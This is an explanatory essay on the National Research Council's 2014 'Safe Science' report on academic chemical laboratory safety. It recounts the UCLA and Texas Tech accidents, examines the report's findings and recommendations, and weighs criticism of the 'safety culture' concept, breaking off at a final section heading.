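# The National Research Council's "Safe Science" report (2014) and safety culture in research labs

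## What happened at UCLA and Texas Tech, and why was the report written?

The National Research Council's *Safe Science: Promoting a Culture of Safety in Academic Chemical Research* (2014) examines how American universities handle the dangers of chemistry research. The National Research Council was then the part of the US National Academies that convened expert committees to advise government and other clients. Six sponsors paid for the study: the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American Chemical Society (the chemists' professional body), and two companies, ExxonMobil Chemical and DuPont. They asked the committee to compare practices and beliefs in non-industrial laboratories with what behavioural scientists know about working safely, to look for lessons in nuclear power, aviation and medicine, and to identify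 who would have to act to make laboratories safer.

A university research group works under a principal investigator (PI), the faculty member who raises its money and directs it. The university's environmental health and safety (EHS) office trains researchers, inspects their laboratories and gives advice. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Safety culture, a vaguer term, means an organisation's shared values and beliefs about safety, or how much safety counts there against other priorities. The committee's introduction quotes two earlier definitions. An American Chemical Society task force in 2012 called it "a reflection of the actions, attitudes, and behaviors of its members toward safety". The Council's own handbook, *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), describes it as "habitual risk assessment, experiment planning, and consideration of worst-case possibilities".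 The handbook's version is easier to check against events, since one can ask whether anybody considered the worst case before an experiment. At UCLA in 2008 and Texas Tech in 2010, nobody had done so in any organised way.

### The fire at UCLA

Sheharbano (Sheri) Sangji was 22 and applying to law schools when she took a job in Patrick Harran's organic chemistry group at the University of California, Los Angeles. She started on 13 October 2008, five months after finishing a chemistry degree at Pomona College. Harran had arrived that July, and his group was working in crowded temporary rooms until its permanent laboratory was ready. Two later accounts reconstruct what Sangji was doing on the afternoon of 29 December. *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report* (Baudendistel, 2009) was written by a criminal investigator for Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, and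 *Learning From UCLA* (Kemsley, 2009) was written by a reporter working from public records.

Sangji was drawing up tert-butyllithium, a liquid reagent that catches fire on contact with air. She needed it for the first step of a synthesis she had run once before, on 17 October. This time she was making three times as much, which took 159.5 ml of the reagent. She was moving it from its bottle to a flask about 53 ml at a time with a 60 ml plastic syringe.

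Her method departed at nearly every point from the instructions that the manufacturer, Sigma-Aldrich, publishes for this transfer. The needle should be one to two feet long, so that the bottle can stay upright in a clamp. Hers was about two inches long according to Baudendistel, or an inch and a half according to Kemsley, so she had to either tip the bottle with one hand while working the syringe with the other or lay the bottle on its side. Nitrogen pressure should push the plunger back, but Harran's group accepted pulling it by hand. The syringe should hold twice the volume being transferred, because a plunger near the end of its barrel is easy to pull out. For transfers over 50 ml, the company recommends a double-ended needle, which carries the liquid under pressure from one sealed vessel to another.

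The plunger came out, and the liquid spilled over her hands and torso and ignited. Sangji was not wearing a lab coat, and her synthetic sweater caught fire. She ran towards the exit, away from the emergency shower in the room. Wei Feng Chen, a postdoctoral researcher working nearby, wrapped his lab coat around her, dropped it when it began to burn, and poured water over her from a sink. Nobody used the shower until the emergency crew arrived and put her under it. She had second- and third-degree burns over about 43 per cent of her body, and she died eighteen days later, on 16 January 2009.

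Some details will stay uncertain. Sangji told fire investigators that she had pulled the plunger out too far and that hexane, a flammable solvent, had spilled on her clothes. Kemsley writes that there was an open flask of hexane in the fume hood, but Baudendistel found no open container of it in or around the hood. The plunger might have come loose for other reasons, such as a used syringe seizing up or a closed gas line, and the records don't describe the hood immediately after the fire.

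### Training and lab coats

In May 2009, Cal/OSHA cited UCLA for four violations, three of them "serious", and fined it $31,875. The agency found that the university had not adequately trained laboratory staff in chemical safety, kept training records, corrected known faults or required suitable clothing.

Harran's first account of Sangji's training did not hold up. He told UCLA's fire marshals that she had learned the procedure from an experienced postdoc and had carried it out, he thought, three times. Her notebook shows one earlier run. The postdoc, Paul Hurley, could not recall formally training her in the syringe method and did not believe he had ever read the manufacturer's bulletin, which Harran had at first described as the group's standard procedure. Harran told Baudendistel that each generation in his field passes such knowledge to the next, and called it "lore". UCLA held its general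 safety class once a quarter, and Sangji, who had started too late for the autumn session, would have attended in January.

An EHS officer had already inspected Harran's rooms on 30 October 2008 and written that people there were working without lab coats, gloves or eye protection. A week later the officer asked to meet Harran to go over the findings. Harran asked whether the meeting could wait until his group had moved, and the officer agreed, but the group didn't move until January, after the fire.

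Baudendistel found no evidence that anyone had ever issued Sangji a lab coat. He also found that the EHS office knew researchers across campus worked without them and regarded this as "part of the culture". UCLA's former manager of chemical safety told him that "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did". Two UCLA graduate students had already been burned while working without lab coats, one in November 2007 and one a week before Sangji's fire. Cal/OSHA later fined the university $23,900 over the 2007 accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*.

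Baudendistel concluded that a written procedure, proper training and flame-resistant clothing would have prevented Sangji's death. Harran thought a cotton lab coat was sufficient for this reagent, but Baudendistel judged it wholly inadequate. Sangji's lack of a lab coat drew wide attention, but a cotton one might not have saved her.

### The criminal case

Sangji's family thought regulators had let the university off too lightly, the Los Angeles Times reported in *UCLA lab fire probe criticized* (2009). The agency's first inquiry had found no intentional violation (Daily Bruin, 2012). But in a December 2009 report, Baudendistel recommended charging both Harran and UCLA with involuntary manslaughter and felony breaches of the labour code, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012).

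Prosecutors brought charges only under the labour code. On 27 December 2011, the Los Angeles County district attorney charged Harran and the Regents, the university's governing board, with three felony counts each of wilfully violating safety standards and so causing a death. This was nearly three years after Sangji died, though the National Research Council committee wrote "nearly two". Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison. The Los Angeles Times article *Felony charges filed against UC and a UCLA chemistry professor* reported that a former head of the American Chemical Society's safety division believed these were the first criminal charges over an accident in an academic laboratory.

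The Regents settled first, in July 2012, when the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office dropped every charge against them under a *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement*. In return, the Regents accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, promised not to deny it in public, and endowed a $500,000 law scholarship in Sangji's name. They also agreed that the university's chemistry departments would follow detailed safety terms for four years, with each campus's safety director certifying compliance twice a year under penalty of perjury. The Regents entered no plea, although the committee called the settlement a plea agreement. Prosecutors said they settled partly because a conviction might harm the whole university, including through the loss of research funding.

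In April 2013 a judge ordered Harran to stand trial, as *UCLA professor to stand trial in death of assistant in lab fire* (Christensen, 2013) reported. The case never went to trial because he reached a deferred prosecution agreement in June 2014. Under the agreement, the four counts he then faced would lapse after five years if he did 800 hours of community service, taught summer chemistry courses to inner-city students and paid $10,000 to a burn centre. Prosecutors had waited until after the preliminary hearing to negotiate so that there would be a public record of the accident, according to a news story quoted in *C&EN full story on the Harran settlement* (Chemjobber, 2014). UCLA stressed that Harran did not have to plead guilty, but he acknowledged in court that he was "ultimately responsible for the safety of personnel", as *Deal settles prosecution of UCLA chemistry professor in lab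 fire death* (Fox News, 2014) reported. By then, according to the Daily Bruin (2014), the University of California had spent almost $4.5 million on legal fees, roughly 140 times the original fine.

On 6 September 2018 a judge found that Harran had met his conditions and dismissed the case nine months early. Prosecutors objected but would not explain why, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. Sangji's sister Naveen told the Los Angeles Times that the family learned of the decision five days later. They had planned to speak at the final hearing.

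The two sides never agreed on whether the death was a crime. Kevin Reed, UCLA's vice chancellor for legal affairs, called it "a tragedy but not a crime" in the Daily Bruin's *DA reaches settlement with UC Regents in UCLA lab fire case* (2012). Harran and UCLA maintained that Sangji was a seasoned chemist who knew the procedure and chose not to wear protective gear. Her family wanted a trial and called the 2014 deal "barely a slap on the wrist" in a statement reported by WTOP. The evidence favours the family on her experience, at least, because her undergraduate adviser and her previous employer both told Baudendistel that she had never worked with reagents that ignite in air. No jury ruled on whether the failures were wilful.

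### The explosion at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010, just over a year after the UCLA fire, an explosive compound went off in a graduate student's hands at Texas Tech University. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, had concentrated on industry until then. The Texas Tech explosion led to its first investigation of an academic laboratory, and its report, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, is the fullest account of the accident.

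The student, in his fifth year, was working on an explosives-detection project funded by the Department of Homeland Security. He had never handled explosives before joining the project and had no formal training in them, only his own reading. He and a first-year student he was mentoring were making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. The project's two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth, and they relied on senior students to pass it on. None of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 or 300 milligrams.

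Testing used up material, and the two students worried that small batches might differ from one another. So they decided, without consulting the PIs, to make enough for all the tests at once. The batch came to about 10 grams, or a hundred times the PIs' limit, though nobody weighed it. (The committee's introduction says only "more than 10 times".)

The product was lumpy, so the older student put about half of it in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the lumps with a pestle. Small amounts had not exploded on impact when wet, and he assumed that a large amount would behave the same way. He finished, took off his goggles and walked away, then came back without them to stir the compound "one more time", and it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face and injured an eye. The mortar had held about ten times the 500-milligram limit that a safety review panel later recommended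 for the project. Under US Navy guidelines, 500 milligrams can injure a person, but not permanently.

Some of the evidence suggests that the student himself was at fault. According to university interview records cited in *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010), a labmate told him in 2009 that he was scaling up too far, and the student replied that things were "just fine". Texas Tech's vice president for research accused him of carelessness but conceded that the university had not taken safety seriously enough. The labmate apparently never told either PI, though, and one PI told investigators that she had never checked how much her students were making.

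### Holes that line up

The board's investigators placed the student's mistakes within a model devised by James Reason, a researcher on human error. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another, with an accident happening when the holes line up. At Texas Tech the slice closest to the explosion was the student, who made too much and left his goggles off. Behind him was the research group, where no written rule set a limit or required anyone to consult a PI before exceeding it. Next was the university, whose inspectors frequently reported violations in the chemistry laboratories and often saw nothing done about them. The outermost slice was the funder, Homeland Security, whose agreement had conditions for research on people and animals but none specific to work with explosives.

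In this way of thinking, active failures are mistakes by the person doing the work. Latent failures are earlier decisions by people higher up that made those mistakes likely or harmful. Fixing latent failures can prevent more kinds of accident. A reminder about goggles might prevent a repeat of this accident, but a rule that someone must review any scale-up would prevent many different ones.

An investigator cannot use the model to determine which hole mattered most, a limit that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board acknowledged in a footnote. Investigators can find gaps at every level after almost any accident, and some of those gaps will have made no difference. For instance, most of the chemistry graduate students had not taken the university's general safety class, but the board thought the class would probably not have prevented the explosion.

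The board made three main criticisms of the university:

- Texas Tech had not assessed or controlled physical hazards such as explosions. Its safety plan followed a federal laboratory standard aimed chiefly at toxic exposure, so its demand for written procedures covered carcinogens but not explosives.
- It had no working system for recording accidents and near misses and learning from them.
- Oversight was weak at every level, from the PIs to the administration. The EHS office could not close a laboratory, and it reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over the faculty.

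The second criticism was based on two near misses in the same research groups about three years earlier. In one, a reaction began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs. The student running it followed a colleague's advice to take it out of its ice bath, the banging grew worse, and she fled. The lesson recorded at the time was that she should have stayed to inform the emergency crew; nobody asked why she had been running the reaction without a hazard assessment. In the other, a student mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive. The PI found out at a group meeting and immediately divided the explosive into smaller amounts. Nobody reported this outside the groups, and some of the students there in 2010 had not heard of either event.

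However, the student who was later injured had been in the room for the exchange about the 30 grams. He knew of the near miss and still made 10 grams. This is some evidence that circulating such stories is not enough. The board suggested going further, with written procedures on the dangers of scaling up, repeated to each new member of the group.

By 2011 the board had gathered preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001. No national system counted such incidents, and nobody could calculate a rate without knowing how many people were working and for how long. The board called for a larger study of academic laboratory safety. The American Chemical Society's 2012 report partly met that need, but it dealt mostly with undergraduate teaching laboratories, where students repeat well-understood procedures. The National Research Council committee therefore set out to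 study research laboratories. It interpreted the UCLA and Texas Tech investigations as showing the same primary cause, a deficient safety culture, and made safety culture its subject.

### A death at Dartmouth

The committee also described an older accident that does not fit this diagnosis. Karen Wetterhahn, a chemistry professor at Dartmouth College, specialized in toxic metals. In August 1996 she was transferring dimethylmercury between containers when she spilled one or a few drops on her left glove. She was working in a fume hood with goggles and disposable latex gloves, as standard protocol then required. She cleaned her equipment, took off the gloves, washed her hands and thought no more about it.

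About five months later she began to have trouble seeing, speaking, hearing and walking, and doctors diagnosed acute mercury poisoning. She went into a coma in February 1997 and died on 8 June. Tests showed only after her death that dimethylmercury passes through latex almost at once. It also passes through neoprene, one of the materials the compound's safety data sheets had recommended, so even a chemist who followed the sheets could have died in the same way.

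## Why did the committee think university labs were unsafe?

The National Research Council committee explained the problem in 16 numbered findings. Most are about how universities organise and reward research, and only a few mention chemicals. The findings and supporting chapters describe a chain of causes that starts with how professors advance their careers and ends with students not mentioning hazards.

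### From the grant to the bench

The committee's explanation starts with the autonomy of principal investigators (PIs). It compared a PI to a small-business owner, who is responsible for every function of the enterprise and doesn't answer directly to a boss about safety. In this analogy, presidents, provosts and deans are more like mayors than chief executives. A mayor relies on inspections, fines and the occasional closure rather than telling shopkeepers how to run a safe shop. Universities rely on environmental health and safety (EHS) surveys in much the same way. One result, according to Finding 5, is that faculty, researchers and EHS staff are unclear about who is responsible for what.

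The committee held that academic hierarchy and competition can hold back a safety culture (Finding 7), and that universities often give too little incentive for safety and sometimes create disincentives (Finding 4). Principal investigators (PIs) have to raise outside grants to pay for equipment, supplies and often students, and universities give funding and publications priority when they decide on promotion, salary and space. Grant work also keeps PIs out of the laboratory. The committee quoted a 2007 survey in which faculty spent an average of 42 per cent of their time on administrative requirements. PIs therefore leave daily supervision to postdocs and graduate students, who often have neither the training nor the authority for it.

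Students depend on the principal investigator who runs their lab for their pay, their degree and their start in a career. The committee found that this power differential may make them less willing to raise safety concerns (Finding 8). Students and postdocs told the committee that they didn't feel able to take concerns to labmates or advisers, and didn't believe they could push for changes without suffering for it. Students also have reasons to hurry. One said "time is thesis", meaning that students who produce results faster graduate sooner.

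Department chairs and EHS offices are badly placed to step in. Chairs usually serve for three to five years and then return to the ordinary faculty, alongside any colleagues they disciplined. EHS offices often report through facilities, finance or risk management, while research reports through another branch of the university. This arrangement developed because early safety programmes concentrated on maintenance, dining halls and residences, where most injuries happened. The committee made no separate finding about either the chairs or the reporting lines, though Finding 5 comes closest.

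"Safe Science" found that universities differ in how much they spend on laboratory safety (Finding 3). Some pay centrally for prescription safety glasses and chemical waste disposal, but others charge them to the principal investigator's grants. The committee argued that charging grants encourages shortcuts, since a group that buys fewer glasses or disposes of less waste has more money left for research.

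Most academic researchers, like Sangji and the student at Texas Tech, are still early in their training and may not recognise the risks of their work (Finding 9). They also regularly work alone or at odd hours with little oversight (Finding 10). In 2011, a Yale undergraduate working alone in a chemistry department's machine shop was killed when a lathe caught her hair. Turnover is high, so research groups must keep teaching the same lessons. Some departments rotate new students through several laboratories, usually three, for between three weeks and three months each, and each move exposes them to new hazards. Many undergraduate courses now use tiny quantities of chemicals, which protects beginners but leaves them with little experience of larger reactions.

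The committee considered safety training inadequate. Training varies widely between institutions and groups (Finding 15), and too little of it is given early or is specific to the laboratory (Finding 16). Researchers may not appreciate the hazards of the materials they handle, especially in fields such as biology and engineering, where they have had less training in chemistry (Finding 13). They also don't routinely carry out hazard analysis, which means working out before an experiment what could go wrong, how serious it could be, and how to prevent or contain it (Finding 14).

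The last two causal findings explain why universities are slow to notice these problems. Safety offices mostly track lagging indicators, which are counts of past harm such as injuries. They make little use of leading indicators, which are signs of risk available beforehand, such as near misses and inspection results (Finding 11). Where institutions punish people after an incident, people often suppress or distort information about it (Finding 12).

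The other three findings don't describe causes of danger in the same way. Finding 1 is that many institutions are starting to treat safety as a core value, and that a strong safety culture does more good than compliance alone. In Finding 2, the committee counted safety culture as part of the responsible conduct of research. Finding 6 is that researchers' involvement in safety varies across academia.

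### Technology, systems and culture

The committee took its framework from research on industrial safety, whose history the National Research Council divided into three overlapping periods. In the first, the technology period, engineers tried to control hazards with better equipment. They preferred to eliminate a hazard or, if they couldn't, to contain it. Warnings and protective clothing ranked last because they leave the hazard in place. By this ranking, the double-ended needle that Sangji didn't use was a better safeguard than the lab coat she didn't wear, since it would have contained the hazard.

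In the second period, researchers looked at whole systems of people, equipment and management. The distinction between active and latent failures, which the Chemical Safety Board applied to Texas Tech, comes from this period. A latent failure can exist for years before it contributes to an accident, and an organisation can gradually become less safe without anyone intending it. This is why the committee looked for causes in tenure rules and reporting lines. For example, a professor can take on too many grants, or a university can put EHS under the wrong vice president, long before an accident happens.

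The third period focused on culture. The term "safety culture" came into use after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, when investigators concluded that good equipment and procedures were not enough if an organisation didn't encourage people to work safely. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) explained that culture might matter so much because it is pervasive, so it can open gaps in many layers of defence at once and keep them open. But he thought an unsafe culture was more likely to play a part in organisational accidents than in individual ones, and a laboratory fire can look like either. Sangji was doing the transfer herself and was the only person badly hurt, so the theory fits her death less well than it fits Chernobyl, although several layers of oversight had failed beforehand.

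The committee also used a classification by the sociologist Ron Westrum, who sorted organisations by how they handle information:

- In a pathological culture, people seek power and guard information as a personal resource. The committee called this a blame culture.
- In a bureaucratic culture, people follow rules, and often ignore information or don't welcome it. The committee called this a compliance culture.
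- In a generative culture, people care about performance and try to get the right information to the right person at the right time.

The committee's description of universities fits the bureaucratic type, though it never explicitly classified them that way. In the committee's account, university staff talk about laboratory safety in terms of compliance with written rules. Safety officers justify their demands by saying that the law requires them, researchers see the demands as an outside annoyance, and the legal minimum becomes the target. Administrators also write one policy for very different laboratories. After its settlement with prosecutors, the University of California had to rework its draft laboratory safety policies because researchers objected that they were impractical.

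The two accidents also fit Westrum's bureaucratic type, in which an organization receives information but does little with it. Inspectors at both universities had reported problems beforehand, but their reports led to little action.

It is hard to blame a compliance mentality for the UCLA accident, though, because Cal/OSHA's citations show that the university hadn't complied. Given Baudendistel's conclusions about training and clothing, just following the rules might have saved Sangji. Texas Tech fits the committee's argument better, because the federal standard behind its safety plan had little to do with explosives.

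### How much of this did the committee know?

The National Research Council committee drew on what it heard from researchers, faculty and others, its visits to academic laboratories, research on safety culture in other industries, and its members' own expertise. It did not survey laboratories or compare groups that had accidents with groups that didn't.

The committee presented some of its claims tentatively. It wrote that "experience and anecdotal evidence" supported its description of research groups as "fiefdoms". It also wrote that "it appears" that department chairs' duties rarely mention safety culture, and that "it is not clear" how far tenure guidelines take safety into account. It called its view that outside reviews of departments seldom examine safety a "perception", based mainly on reviews in which its members had taken part.

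Some of the report's findings are less cautious than the discussion behind them. In its chapter on current conditions, the National Research Council committee wrote that in many laboratories "it is not clear" whether anyone carries out hazard analyses in a standard form. In Finding 14, it stated without qualification that academics don't routinely do so. Finding 4, on weak incentives, is also firmer than the discussion of tenure guidelines behind it. In Finding 8, however, the committee wrote only that the power differential "may" affect whether people speak up.

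Some of the National Research Council committee's evidence came from settings very different from university labs. To support the claim that pressure to produce results can cause injuries, the committee cited research on how psychological stress affects the load on the lower spine. Its discussion of young researchers' attitudes to risk relied partly on studies of working teenagers, though it acknowledged that university students are not adolescents. These studies make it plausible that pressure and attitudes to risk contribute to chemical accidents, but they don't show that they do.

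Some parts of the committee's explanation have stronger evidence than others. Anyone can check whether a university charges safety glasses to grants or puts environmental health and safety under its finance office. Poor supervision is well documented in both of the main accidents. The claim that students keep quiet because they fear their principal investigator (PI) rests mostly on testimony, with little support from the two accidents. At Texas Tech, a labmate warned the student but apparently never went to a PI. Nobody knows why, and the PIs there had also failed to ask.

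The committee's diagnosis also can't explain why one group has a serious accident and its neighbour doesn't, because nearly all American research universities have autonomous PIs, competitive grants and dependent students. These shared features could raise the danger everywhere, but explaining why some groups have more accidents would require comparing groups that differ in supervision, training or willingness to report.

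### Surveys and accident counts

The best-known survey from the period came from UCLA's Center for Laboratory Safety, which the university set up after Sangji's death. Nature reported the early results in January 2013. Of roughly 2,400 scientists who responded, 86 per cent thought their laboratories were safe, yet just under half had been injured, with injuries ranging from animal bites to inhaling chemicals. This supports the committee's suspicion that researchers misjudge their risks. But the survey can't give an injury rate for academic chemists, because the respondents chose to take part and worked in many sciences besides chemistry. Injuries such as animal bites are also a poor guide to the chance of a fatal fire.

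Accident counts miss most of what happens. Just under half of the survey's 2,400 respondents, more than a thousand people, had been injured, while the Chemical Safety Board listed 120 university incidents. The two figures measure different things, and many of the injuries were minor, but the gap suggests how much a list of known incidents can leave out. For example, a burn at UCLA in 2007 went unreported. If the committee was right that fear and punishment discourage reporting, the groups with the worst safety cultures will also report the least, so a short list of accidents doesn't necessarily mean that a department is safe.

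In 2013, research executives from Dow, Corning and DuPont wrote in Chemical & Engineering News, the American Chemical Society's magazine, that a researcher was 11 times more likely to be hurt in an academic lab than in an industrial one. They attributed the figure to statistics from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Official injury statistics don't support such a precise ratio. The statistics cover only employees, so they leave out students the university doesn't employ, and they don't separate a university's chemists from its cooks and groundskeepers. The National Research Council committee noted that university injuries are most common in facilities, dining and residential work.

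DuPont was one of the study's sponsors, but the committee's findings include no figure for how many times more dangerous academic laboratories are than industrial ones. The committee relied on qualitative evidence to argue that industry is safer. Company recruiters often complain that new PhDs lack safety consciousness, and companies can dismiss people who break safety rules. Academic laboratories may well be more dangerous, but nobody had the data to say by how much. Other kinds of laboratory also have serious failures. The committee described a 2008 accident at a federal laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, where a researcher broke a bottle of plutonium sulfate and tried to wash his hands in a sink, and plutonium got into the city's sewers.

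### Does "culture" hide power?

Even with better data, people would dispute whether "culture" is the right explanation. In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) reviewed how engineers, managers and journalists had come to talk about safety culture. She found more than 2,250 articles using the phrase between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade and none before 1980. She thought the phrase had spread partly because it moved responsibility for accidents away from the people with the most power to prevent them.

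Silbey argued that from the nineteenth century, regulators, insurers, unions and courts spread the cost of industrial accidents and gave powerful organisations reasons to prevent them. From the 1980s, governments and courts weakened many of these arrangements. Over the same period, safety culture became a popular idea, and its advocates asked each worker to take personal responsibility for safety. Silbey claimed only that the two trends suited each other, not that one caused the other. This is the most speculative part of her case, since many other things changed in those decades, and she acknowledged that major accidents had also drawn attention to safety.

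Researchers who treat culture as a cause usually measure it by asking people about their attitudes and behaviour, so their remedies tend to target attitudes, often those of the lowest-ranking workers. Silbey's example is the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had relied on personal injury rates, which were improving. It had cited worker fatigue as a root cause, and managers had treated that fatigue as a weakness in the workers. An independent panel pointed out that the workers were tired because BP had chosen to meet its production needs with routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

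Silbey also objected to the assumption that everyone in an organisation wants the same thing. Safety benefits everybody, but not equally, because managers may gain from faster production while workers suffer the injuries. She wrote that "one is hard-pressed to find a reference to power", conflict or inequality in the literature promoting safety culture. Her article ends with seventeenth-century demonstrations before the Royal Society, where people blamed the assistants, rather than the gentlemen scientists or the equipment, when an air pump exploded.

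This criticism is less damaging to the National Research Council committee than to most of the work Silbey reviewed, because Findings 7 and 8 are about hierarchy and dependence, and the committee placed much of the responsibility on presidents, provosts and PIs. The committee also quoted a sentence from her article, which says that lower-level people often hold critical information but can't persuade their superiors to believe it. After "critical information", the committee left out the words "and counterhegemonic views" without marking the gap. Silbey meant views that challenge what those in charge take for granted. The omission turns a sentence about conflict into one about communication, which the committee used to support getting workers more involved in safety.

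The committee's remedies were also milder than its diagnosis. The National Research Council committee recognised that paying students from their PI's grants creates a potential conflict with safety, and suggested that separating students' pay from those grants might help. That would change the power differential itself, but the committee left it out of its formal recommendations. Instead, it asked PIs, who hold the power, to take steps to counter the differential. It also wanted each researcher to "play a leadership role" in safety, including students who had told the committee they were afraid to speak.

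Silbey would look for what she called countervailing power, groups with the independence and resources to oppose those in charge. Events at UCLA give her some support. After a state agency investigated a death there, the university made safety training mandatory for all laboratory personnel and offered it weekly instead of quarterly. But the committee understood well that if reporting an accident can lead to a fine or a prosecution, PIs and universities have more reason to hide it, which makes it harder to get the information needed to prevent the next one.

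## What did the report recommend, and have labs become safer?

The National Research Council committee made nine recommendations in four groups. Its leaders wrote in the report's preface that they had tried not to produce a list of new regulations. Most of the recommendations therefore assign someone a responsibility and leave the details open.

| Group | Recommendation | Who should act | Cause it addresses |
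|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | 1. Show that safety is a core value | President and other leaders | Competing demands on leaders' attention |
| Institution | 2. Count work on safety culture towards promotion, tenure and pay | Provost, with faculty governance | Careers that depend on grants and papers |
| Institution | 3. Identify which research the university has the resources to do safely | Heads of research, department chairs | Uneven spending on safety |
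| Institution | 4. Set policy, fund it and write a risk management plan | Presidents and chancellors | Confusion over who is responsible |
| Research group | 5. Make more use of teams and support offices | Department chairs, PIs | Hierarchy and students' dependence on PIs |
| Research group | 6. Give researchers, PIs and EHS staff a way to work together | Department chairs | Poor relations between laboratories and EHS |
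| Data and hazards | 7. Report accidents and near misses without punishment, through a shared national system | Universities, four national associations, PIs | Fear that suppresses information |
| Data and hazards | 8. Put a hazard analysis in the notebook before the experiment | Researchers and PIs | Experiments planned without asking what could go wrong |
| Training | 9. Add to initial and refresher training | Department leaders and PIs, with EHS | Late, generic training |

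Only Recommendation 1 contains the word "must", and compliance with it is among the hardest to check. Some of the most concrete advice appears outside the numbered recommendations. In its summary, the National Research Council committee urged universities to pay for protective equipment and waste disposal from central funds, and suggested that senior environmental health and safety (EHS) officials report through research management. The committee also wanted training to go beyond online quizzes. For example, an EHS officer and a principal investigator might stage a chemical spill and ask a student to clean it up.

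### Safety and tenure

Universities usually judge professors on teaching, research and service. "Safe Science" recommended that provosts work with faculty governing bodies to add safety to these criteria (Recommendation 2). The National Research Council committee argued that this would give professors a reason to make their laboratories safer before an accident, and give them credit for the work. Departments could use unannounced checks to track each professor's progress.

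This recommendation directly addresses the incentives that the committee blamed, but its effect would depend on what universities measured. If they counted accidents, a professor coming up for tenure would gain by hiding them. The committee preferred leading indicators, including near misses, but a high count of those could mean that a laboratory is dangerous or that its members report near misses honestly. A more reliable measure would be whether a group analyses its hazards and fixes the faults that inspectors find.

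Universities show little sign of having changed their criteria. In *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, Ménard and Trant (2020) described similar proposals by Neal Langerman, a former chair of the American Chemical Society's safety division, and wrote that nobody had implemented them. Ménard and Trant also knew of no PI who had lost a job or funding because of a poor safety record.

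### Learning from near misses

The committee modeled Recommendation 7 on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of a crash. A flight crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too soon and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines, according to the National Academies' *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

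The system dates from 1976. It belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, but NASA runs it so that it is independent of the regulator. The National Research Council committee described how it works:

1. A pilot or other aviation worker describes a near miss online or by post, including the sequence of events, the causes and any human factors. Giving a name is optional.
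2. NASA's analysts check the report. Once they are satisfied with the information, they remove any contact details.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, the analysts can send an alert to organisations in the industry. They also keep a public, searchable database of reports.
4. The FAA cannot normally use a report in enforcement.

People had submitted more than a million reports by the time the committee wrote, including over 70,000 in 2012. With a similar system for chemists, other universities could have learned about the 30 grams of explosive that a Texas Tech student made by mistake.

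The committee's proposed reporting system differed from aviation's in ways that could make it weaker. Aviation's system is voluntary and confidential, so analysts can know who wrote a report while they check it. The committee wanted an anonymous system, which would make checking harder, and wanted PIs to require their students to use it. It also gave the job of building the system to the American Chemical Society and three associations of universities and colleges. None of them is a regulator, so none could promise that a report wouldn't lead to a fine.

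Incident reports are also harder to keep anonymous in chemistry than in aviation. The committee recognised that a useful report would need to describe the chemicals and how experienced the people involved were. Many pilots fly the same route, but a student may be the only person in a department making a particular compound, so a PI could easily work out who had written the report.

Student safety teams have met this problem. For *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)*, Martin, Miller and Pinkhassik interviewed 16 teams at American universities. Several had set up systems for reporting near misses, but students didn't use them, even though they mentioned near misses in casual conversation. Many teams blamed fear of retaliation, and said students believed the details would identify them even on an anonymous form. Others found that students weren't interested or thought nothing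 dangerous happened in their laboratories. The teams' explanations are second-hand, but they come from people who had tried the remedy, and they support the committee's claim about the power differential.

In their review, Ménard and Trant found no central database of academic laboratory accidents and no organisation with the job or the money to run one. Several researchers had started voluntary databases, but these were too incomplete to guide policy.

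### A hazard analysis for Texas Tech

In Recommendation 8, the National Research Council committee asked researchers and PIs to put a hazard analysis in the laboratory notebook before each experiment. It thought this especially important when researchers are new to an experiment or are scaling it up. The Texas Tech students were scaling theirs up to about 10 grams. The facts the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported suggest four points at which a question could have stopped them.

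1. **Before making the batch: how much do we need, and what happens if all of it explodes?** The laboratory's two heating tests used between 2 and 20 milligrams each. Its impact test, in which a weight falls on a sample, used 15 to 20 milligrams per drop. Ten grams would have been enough for at least 500 drops. Asking about the worst case should also have sent the students to their PIs.
2. **Before relying on a solvent: at what quantity have we shown that wetting prevents an explosion?** The students had no evidence that it would work for the five grams or so in the mortar.
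3. **Before using the pestle: do we have to break up the lumps by hand?** The older student believed that the particles needed to be uniform. He could have worked on a tiny portion at a time, or from behind a shield.
4. **Before stirring again: is this step in the plan, and what will protect me?** Goggles might have saved his eye from injury, but not his fingers. People in the laboratory treated wearing them as a personal choice.

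Asking about quantity would have helped most, because it would have prevented anyone from making a dangerous amount. But the form might have failed if the two students had filled it in alone, because they believed that hexane made the compound safe to handle and could have listed it as the precaution. Much therefore depends on whether a PI reads and questions the analysis. The group would also have needed better records, since its notebooks had no dates and did not always give amounts.

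After the Texas Tech explosion, the Chemical Safety Board called for guidance on assessing hazards that was suited to research laboratories, according to its web page *Texas Tech University Chemistry Lab Explosion*. The American Chemical Society published guidelines in 2013. Even so, in a 2016 survey by Schröder and colleagues, only 18 per cent of academic researchers reported assessing risks, compared with 43 per cent in industry and 36 per cent in government. Industry's figure is also low, which weakens the case for treating industrial laboratories as the standard.

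### Rewards and enforcement

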